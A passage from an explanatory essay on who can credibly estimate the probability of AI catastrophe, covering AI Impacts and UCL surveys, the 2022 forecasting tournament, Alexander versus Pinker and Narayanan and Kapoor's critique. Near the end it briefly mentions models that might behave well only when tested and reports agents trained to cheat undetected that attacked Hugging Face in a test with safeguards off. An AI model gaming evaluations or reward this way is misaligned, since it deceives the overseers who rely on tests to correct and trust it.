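People who repeat the result tend to drop the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave the researchers' median view as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it." AI Impacts did not ask that question, but one that combined extinction with disempowerment. Grace lists the combined wording as a weakness of the survey because nobody knows how much of each answer refers to literal extinction, and she sees some evidence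 that the share is small.

### Who answers

Neither survey heard from more than a small part of the people it was meant to represent.

| | AI Impacts, December 2024 | UCL, June–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Responded or started | 2,052 (10.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Analyzed | 1,580 (8.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The UCL team gives its response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace put it at 4% and compared it with 15% for her own 2023 survey, but her 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% counts only the people the UCL team analyzed. The difference is much smaller than she suggested when both rates are calculated the same way and AI Impacts' latest round is used. She also complained that the UCL team had not made clear whom it was surveying. The 2026 paper clarifies that the team chose authors at random from papers in four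 categories of computer science.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. When few people answer, the true result depends mostly on the views of those who didn't. Suppose that 51% of those who replied to AI Impacts put the risk at 10% or more, but only 30% of the nine-tenths who didn't reply would have done so. The true share among everyone invited would then be about 32%. If 60% of those who didn't reply would have done so, the true share would be about 59%.

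AI Impacts did more than the UCL team to limit self-selection. It paid respondents, typically $50, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so that neither worried nor dismissive researchers would be especially drawn to respond. The UCL team offered no payment and assumes there was some self-selection. Grace also reports that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Even if those who dropped out had all been the least worried, the median would have stayed at 5%. The median was the same among respondents who had given the subject little thought, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have created it.

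*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2023 round, reports that most of the groups compared responded at similar rates. However, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These two differences would bias the survey's risk estimates in opposite directions, and neither bias looks large.

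AI Impacts cannot measure how many people refused for Dietterich's reasons. In 2024 it gave people who declined a way to explain why. Twelve did, and two mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected this kind of research to do, such as drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve replies out of thousands of refusals are far too few to support an estimate. Grace's evidence makes it unlikely that self-selection alone produced the median, but it would be unwise to treat 10% as the measured opinion of the whole profession.

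### Other samples and other questions

A survey of AAAI members seems to support the skeptics. Of its 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reported that two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities and just over half were in North America. The survey accompanied a panel that finished its work in spring 2025. Tom Barfield of the news agency AFP wrote that many researchers at the time regarded company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing.

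That result is at least a year and a half old, and it doesn't directly measure opinions about catastrophe. A person who thinks AGI needs a new idea may still expect someone to have it soon. Opinions may also have changed since then. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 22.3% thought AGI already existed. The question and the sample were different, so the fall from 76% to 52.4% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds.

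The October survey, by the news site Cybernews, attracted attention for what researchers wanted done. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 39.2% favored slowing the development of the most advanced models, 15.7% a temporary halt and 25.5% keeping the present pace. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping, which matches the Cybernews figures.

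"More than half" here means about 56 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. The respondents also answered within weeks of Coxon's warning, while it was still in the news. The larger surveys from 2024 found opinion more evenly divided. AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic, and 34% chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. Support for slowing down may well have grown since, but researchers would have to ask a similar sample the same question again to show it.

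The Cybernews respondents rated the danger much as the others did. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But when Cybernews asked which risk would be greatest over the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI and 20.4% chose misaligned systems.

Other surveys select their "experts" differently. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 1,013 people whom it called AI experts. Of these, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The label refers to knowledge of AI, but the question was about the country's future, which an economist or a historian might be as well qualified to judge. The result shows that people who know AI are more hopeful than the public, but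 not that their knowledge is what makes them hopeful.

The meaning of *catastrophe* varies just as much. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changes. But a catastrophe in that study could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. This 10% is therefore not comparable to the 10% from AI Impacts, which is the chance of an outcome as severe as human extinction.

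In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that too little is known to give any estimate, an opinion that a survey leaves out if it publishes only a median.

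### Builders and consequences

The main objection to relying on AI researchers at large is the one behind Karnofsky's comparison with oil companies, that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what it will do to the world. Most researchers have an advantage in judging the pace of AI, and some in judging whether developers can control it, but on the other two parts of the risk claim a specialist in computer vision knows no more than any other well-read person. Some UCL respondents were scientists from other fields who only apply AI tools. And the gap between 2042 and 2098 suggests that many researchers had no settled picture of the future before AI Impacts asked them for one. (How accurate their forecasts have been is a separate matter.)

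Grace concedes much of this, describing the answers as rough estimates and seeing little reason to think them highly reliable. But she gives two reasons to collect them anyway. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed that none do, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, every policy on AI depends on somebody's guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide.

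The first of these reasons is sound. The UCL team could accept it too, since the team values researchers' answers for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, not for their "predictive power." The second is weaker. Many guesses beat a single guess only if their errors tend to cancel out, and researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same news may well be wrong in the same direction. An official also has a better option than a survey or her own hunch, because she can ask virologists the questions about viruses.

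Another reply to the objection is that researchers do not have to foresee the consequences of AI to notice a technical mistake. If the specialists' case depended on an obvious misunderstanding of how AI systems learn, people who train those systems would be well placed to see it, and most would presumably have answered close to 0%. About half of those who responded to the AI Impacts survey gave at least 10%. That is some evidence that the specialists' technical premises are not absurd. It would be much stronger evidence if the respondents had studied the arguments first, but they were only answering a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

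## The case for forecasters with measured records

Superforecasters earned the name in tournaments that scored their predictions, so they learned how good their forecasts were. AI researchers who fill in a 15-minute survey rarely get that feedback. The case for asking superforecasters about AI comes mainly from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began testing expert predictions in the 1980s.

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they were barely more accurate than someone who gives every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Neither a doctorate nor years of experience made much difference to their accuracy, and the famous ones did somewhat worse than the rest. Tetlock later entered a team of volunteers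 in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. The best 2% or so, whom he called superforecasters, stayed ahead of the others in the following years, so their success was not just luck.

If past accuracy predicts future accuracy and credentials do not, a layperson should ask the forecasters with the best scores, even if they have never trained a model. These forecasters can read the specialists' arguments, they tend to ask how often similar warnings came true, and few of them have a career that depends on how dangerous AI is. Goldman thought track records might be the layperson's best evidence, and nobody else in the dispute has a record as well documented. But superforecasters earned their scores mostly on elections, conflicts and economic figures, usually no more than a year or so ahead.

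### How to score a forecast

A pundit who says that a country "may soon face a currency crisis" can never be wrong, because nobody has fixed what counts as a crisis or as soon. Tetlock's remedy, as Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)*, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which a meteorologist devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that an AI will win a certain mathematics contest this year, and Ben gives 20%. If the AI wins, Ana scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Ben scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it loses, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben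 scores 0.04.

One contest says little about either of them, since a person who says 70% should expect to be disappointed three times in ten. Over many events, though, the score rewards people for saying what they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term before it is zero only when the forecaster forecasts exactly p, so exaggerating for attention and hedging out of caution both worsen the score.

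### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, applied these methods to existential risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October and had 169 participants. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects relevant to these risks, including AI.

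Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. The institute gave prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written explanations.

Questions about 2100 needed a different incentive, because no participant could wait for the answers. The institute used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what other participants will say and earn more the closer they come. This gives them a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can grade. But if everyone shares a mistake, the method rewards whoever predicts that mistake best. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

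The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. A later experiment by the institute, with participants chosen for being concerned or skeptical about AI, did not resolve the disagreement either.

Superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, compared with 4% for nuclear weapons. But they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

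Some of their doubts were about literal extinction. Participants argued that killing everyone would be an enormous logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. That reasoning is sensible, but it does not apply to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The tournament had no question about that outcome, so the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate covers only part of existential risk.

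The two groups differed in more than their forecasting records. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so self-selection could explain part of the gap. The reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, which may have drawn some participants toward that figure. Several participants complained afterward that others had made little effort, and one participant had estimated that fewer than 100 people will ever be born.

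Brier scores are unlikely to show which group was right about extinction. Suppose the true chance is 3%. Someone who says 3% has an expected score of 0.0291, and someone who says 0.38% has one of 0.0298. Telling the two forecasts apart with much confidence would take several hundred separate worlds, each facing the same risk.

### What happened to the nearer forecasts

The tournament also had questions with early deadlines, which can be graded. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. The AI questions included four on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Three were about language models' scores, and the fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems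 reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but their forecasts were still poor. If the Olympiad result is treated as a single yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four misses also amount to fewer than four separate pieces of evidence, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and a forecaster who misjudged it would have missed every question.

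Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. This result fits poorly with the argument from Tetlock's work that people with measured records should forecast more accurately. It isn't strong evidence for the experts either, because the two groups had spent months reading each other's reasoning and may have ended up with much the same information.

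The questions on climate technology help explain the tie. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on the AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate technology. So the experts' better results on AI could come from understanding AI, or from a general tendency to expect a lot from new technology, which happened to suit a period of very fast progress in AI.

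Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, a much larger gap than the one between superforecasters and experts. These results suggest that, for forecasts of the next three years, asking enough people matters more than which group is asked.

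### Newer forecasts of AI

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who answer new questions roughly every month. The institute compared the panel's forecasts with recent test results and said in 2026 that the median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress. So the mistake of 2022 does not seem to have been limited to superforecasters, or to have ended when ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI.

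*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI systems match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. This matters because a government mostly wants to know how the danger would change if it passed a certain law. Researchers have begun to study the problem with a computer strategy game, since they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the result differs.

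Tetlock is involved in a project in which AI forecasters estimate the risks of AI. According to Harford, they put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. The project also covers much smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds, which may happen often enough to check the forecasts.

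These low figures are less reassuring because good forecasters do unusually badly on AI. Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and artificial, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations. In November the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check.

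An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this forecast alone doesn't show that the forecasters judged badly. Alexander notes that some experts deny that there is a problem at all. They have a point if the errors share one cause, as the four errors in the tournament probably did. Still, forecasters who learn from their mistakes should sometimes err in the other direction, and they have seldom done so on AI.

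### Researchers and specialists

AI researchers at large have no comparable scores, but AI Impacts has asked them when machines will have an even chance of outdoing people at every task. In 2022 their answer was 2060, in 2023 it was 2047, and in December 2024 it was 2042. Good forecasters also revise their estimates, but the direction of the change shouldn't be predictable. If researchers could have foreseen in 2022 that their next estimate would be earlier, they should have given an earlier date then. Three surveys with partly different respondents are limited evidence, but they suggest the same underestimate that the institute found among its experts.

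Researchers have also expected too much of AI too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within about five years, but hospitals still train them. Hinton was a leading expert on the kind of AI that reads scans, but he was forecasting the future of a medical profession.

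Some early predictions by specialists were much worse. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the organization that became MIRI, thought his small team would build a greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it did not. He was in his early twenties and later disowned much of what he wrote in those years, but a fair record has to include such failures.

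The best-known success is "What 2026 Looks Like," an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote during a weekend workshop in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo 2026) compares the essay with what happened. Kokotajlo foresaw that language models would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then become agents. He was also roughly right about the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, chatbots that change people's political opinions, and an internet split into ideological camps. He has since said that he was probably just wrong about persuasion.

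Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published "AI 2027," a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and, in one of two endings, the resulting AI exterminates humanity. Nardo judges its technical forecasts roughly on track. Its prediction that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026 was wrong, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo writes of "our track record," so the grading is sympathetic, but a sympathetic grader has little reason to invent failures.

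The pattern fits the four parts of the risk claim. Specialists have a respectable record on the pace of AI and a poor one on how society responds. Nardo also credits them with predicting misalignment through reasoning, before anyone could observe it, which would give them a record on whether developers can control AI. That claim is harder to check because the predictions were general and seldom included a probability or a date.

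### Alexander against Pinker

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027," challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to debate the risk from advanced AI before an audience. Pinker had called most of the catastrophe scenarios preposterous. He declined, explaining in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that such debates are a spectator sport. He agreed that bets are useful, but thought they should be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion."

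Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's own predictions about AI. He accuses Pinker of assuming, beginning around the time of GPT-2 in 2019, that each generation of models was about as good as AI would get. In 2022 both took part in an exchange about whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to count the trophies on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that they would, and says that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models still could not infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

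The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also took part in the 2022 exchange. His account, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, broadly confirms that Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, among others, were more impressed by GPT-3's mistakes, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by what it could do.

Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese report on his letter. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously. His main argument, which never claimed that progress would stop, is that intelligence is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, rather than a quantity that can grow without limit. He also holds that even a very intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation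 and experiment.

Alexander answers that a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between models' scores on various tests, so it makes sense to call one model more intelligent than another. This is good evidence against the idea that AI skills are unrelated. It does not refute the parts of Pinker's view that bear most directly on extinction, which are that intelligence cannot substitute for experiments and does not bring a wish to dominate.

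In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) turned to Alexander's record. Pinker observed that "AI 2027" had named 2027 as the single most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. The comparison is a little unfair, because 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of AGI, the median dates were somewhat later, and the scenario puts the extermination itself in mid-2030. Nobody can mark any of these forecasts wrong yet. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points," a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

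Alexander predicted language models better than Pinker did, and Pinker has more or less said so. But Alexander picked the examples himself, and as he reports them, the predictions came without probabilities or deadlines, so they can't be scored. Timing also favors him for now. A skeptic who says machines won't do something soon is proved wrong the day they do it, while a forecast of AGI by a certain year can't be proved wrong until that year is over. If AI stalls in 2028, the comparison will favor Alexander less.

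### From test scores to extinction

People who think a record on nearer questions is relevant to extinction can point out that every forecast of catastrophe includes a forecast of capability. Someone who has underestimated AI for years has probably underestimated its future capability too, and this could affect their estimate of extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, to about 1%, when asked to assume that AGI or something equally transformative arrives by 2070.

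That is a large correction, but it still leaves the forecasters at 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. Most of the remaining gap must come from disagreement about the other three parts of the risk claim, and the results on mathematics tests provide very little evidence about those. A critic could reply that people who misjudged AI so badly probably also misjudge what an AGI could do, in which case even 1% is too low. This is plausible, but no one has yet measured it.

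The direct evidence favors those who doubt that accuracy transfers. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones. With so few questions, luck affects participants' rankings and could hide a weak connection. Still, the tournament gave laypeople no way to settle the dispute by finding the best short-range forecasters and adopting their estimates.

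A good forecasting record can also end suddenly. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke 2026) describes one that did. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their formula amounts to roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until November 13, 2026, so it goes to infinity on that day. It implied 5 billion people in 1990, and the world had passed 5 billion in 1987. After three decades of success, the forecast failed. It implied 26.6 billion people for 2020, but the population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Families had chosen to have fewer children as they grew richer and better educated, and the formula did not account for this.

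Nardo fears something similar for specialists. They did well by taking trend lines seriously when outcomes depended mostly on technology, but politics, economics and relations between countries now increasingly determine what happens. Superforecasters have the stronger record on those subjects because they practiced mostly on elections and conflicts. A reader who went by records alone would therefore trust specialists more on the pace of AI and superforecasters more on how institutions will respond. Nobody has a measured record on controlling a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, but they reject probabilities of extinction altogether.

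When the next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, it will be somewhat easier to judge whether accuracy on such questions carries over to forecasts of extinction. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from those who do not. A clear difference would be the first real evidence that forecasting scores are relevant to judging existential risk, although eight years is short compared with the decades that the extinction forecasts cover.

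## The case that no one is an expert on the probability

Geoffrey Hinton endorsed Hubinger's 10% in a *Newsnight* interview and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it," according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Some people think the second remark makes the first worthless. Jake Gold, a software engineer, complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that when a head of alignment research says "10%," the public assumes it is an expert estimate. But he wrote that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times interviewed in September 2026, has written that predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless."

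In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. It gives the most careful argument that no one is an expert on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. If they are right, it is pointless to ask whether specialists, AI researchers or superforecasters have the best figure, because none of them has the kind of evidence needed to make a figure useful.

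### Three ways to support a probability

If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI, because a percentage looks like the result of a calculation. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic: past frequencies, a tested theory, or the forecaster's own judgment.

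Car insurers estimate the probability of an accident from how often similar drivers have had one. The group of similar cases is called a reference class. The choice of class affects the answer, but perhaps only by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction by AI. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of one.

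It is possible to estimate soundly the probability of a disaster that has never happened to us, such as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large object should hit the Earth. They use physics, with some data from nuclear weapons tests, to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Combining the two results gives the chance of a global catastrophe. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system that obeys known laws.

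There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power an AGI would need by assuming it must do about as many computations as a human brain. Karnofsky relied partly on such estimates. But that assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the estimates concern only capability, not whether people would lose control.

That leaves forecasters to rely on judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after months of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anybody might offer. One idea was that an AI would accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that an AI would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

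### Why a good record does not settle it

Forecasters who cannot explain a number can still ask people to trust their record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that mistakes about rare events hardly change a forecaster's score. Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% for an event whose true chance is one in a million adds about 0.0001 to the expected score, while chance alone adds 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance. They imagined two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. They calculated that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

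The figure of a trillion questions is somewhat misleading, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores equally, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. About 800 of those would have to be about events with a less than 1% chance of happening. Reaching 80,000 is still hopeless in practice, since the tournament has graded 38 questions so far.

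Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument to show that forecasters could be exaggerating the risk without anyone noticing. But with the Brier score, it applies equally to underestimates, so a good score doesn't show that a low figure is right either. A forecaster who says one in a million when the true chance is 1% also loses only 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another common method, penalizes underestimates much more heavily, and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens.

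### What officials owe the public

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they do not object to companies or academics doing so. They object to governments using such figures for AI extinction. An official who restricts what people may build or publish owes them a reason, unlike someone who quotes odds on a horse race. They think a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as an unexplained 10% chance of extinction.

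Officials may learn little from even a well-meant estimate. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

A reader who commented on their essay added that an estimate may already account for what people will do about the danger. If astronomers were certain that we could deflect any large asteroid, they could put the chance of a catastrophic impact near zero, but we would still need to prepare to deflect one. Likewise, a person who says 1% for AI may be assuming that governments will act in time, and we can't tell from the figure alone.

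### When experience makes judgment reliable

People often make good judgments that they cannot explain, so the lack of a model does not by itself discredit an expert. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when such judgments deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. When he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied professionals whose intuition works, such as fire crew commanders. The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

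Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns can recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, even if they can't at first say how. Sick babies show early signs, nurses see many of them, and the tests soon show whether a nurse was right. Kahneman and Klein described picking individual stocks and forecasting politics many years ahead as "zero-validity" environments, where the outcome is effectively unpredictable and no amount of practice produces skill. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

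These conditions apply to intuition, so an astronomer who calculates an orbit doesn't need them. But no calculation produces the probability of extinction by AI. Someone can reason carefully about each step of the argument and still have to rely on intuition to judge how likely that step is.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People feel sure when their evidence fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive, and they can't tell from the feeling alone whether an intuition is skilled or mistaken. In a post that Harford quotes, Hubinger wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His earnestness counters the charge that he and his colleagues are lying, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

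### What people can learn about AI risk

Professionals usually have skill at some of their tasks and little at others that look similar. Kahneman and Klein called this "fractionated expertise" and thought it was typical. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Expertise varies in the same way across the four parts of the risk claim.

People who forecast the pace of AI (A) get feedback every few months, when companies release new models and others test them. Progress has also been fairly regular. Alexander argues that we should assume by default that the next generation will be better than the last, since nobody has a compelling reason to expect a plateau at any particular point. This is a sensible basis for forecasting the next model but a weaker one for forecasting ten years ahead, because nobody has been able to make many ten-year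 forecasts about modern AI and learn from the results.

The part of the claim that best meets the conditions falls under B, whether developers can control AI. A researcher who tests current models for deception can repeat a test many times, change one detail and see the result quickly. After a few years, such a person probably has a trained sense of when a model will misbehave, but nobody has practiced on a superintelligence.

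Even the feedback from current models may mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrowed the term "wicked environment" for a situation that teaches people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early 20th-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and was usually right, because he examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients and infected them himself. AI safety tests could also become wicked environments if models behave well only because they are being tested, since each success would make researchers more confident in a method that doesn't work.

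Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that people read too much into bad results. In its account of the attack on Hugging Face, training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with its standard safeguards switched off. The article compares such tests to extreme test flights for a new aircraft, which are useful, but argues that people have extrapolated far beyond the test conditions. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the attack as a rehearsal for extinction, but the testers still gain real knowledge, just as engineers learn from test flights how a plane fails.

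The conditions hold for some components of the means of harm (C). Security researchers find out quickly whether an attack works, and virologists find out whether an experiment does. Sometimes a physical limit settles a question without any intuition. According to Breakthrough Journal, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war in a 2025 study because there are not enough working warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions might die. But no one has experience of an AI combining such means against humanity.

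Predicting how institutions will respond (D) meets the conditions worst. It is long-term political forecasting, one of Kahneman and Klein's examples of a task at which experience does not help. They point out that the 20th century would surely have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, but nobody can say how.

### Replies to "no one knows"

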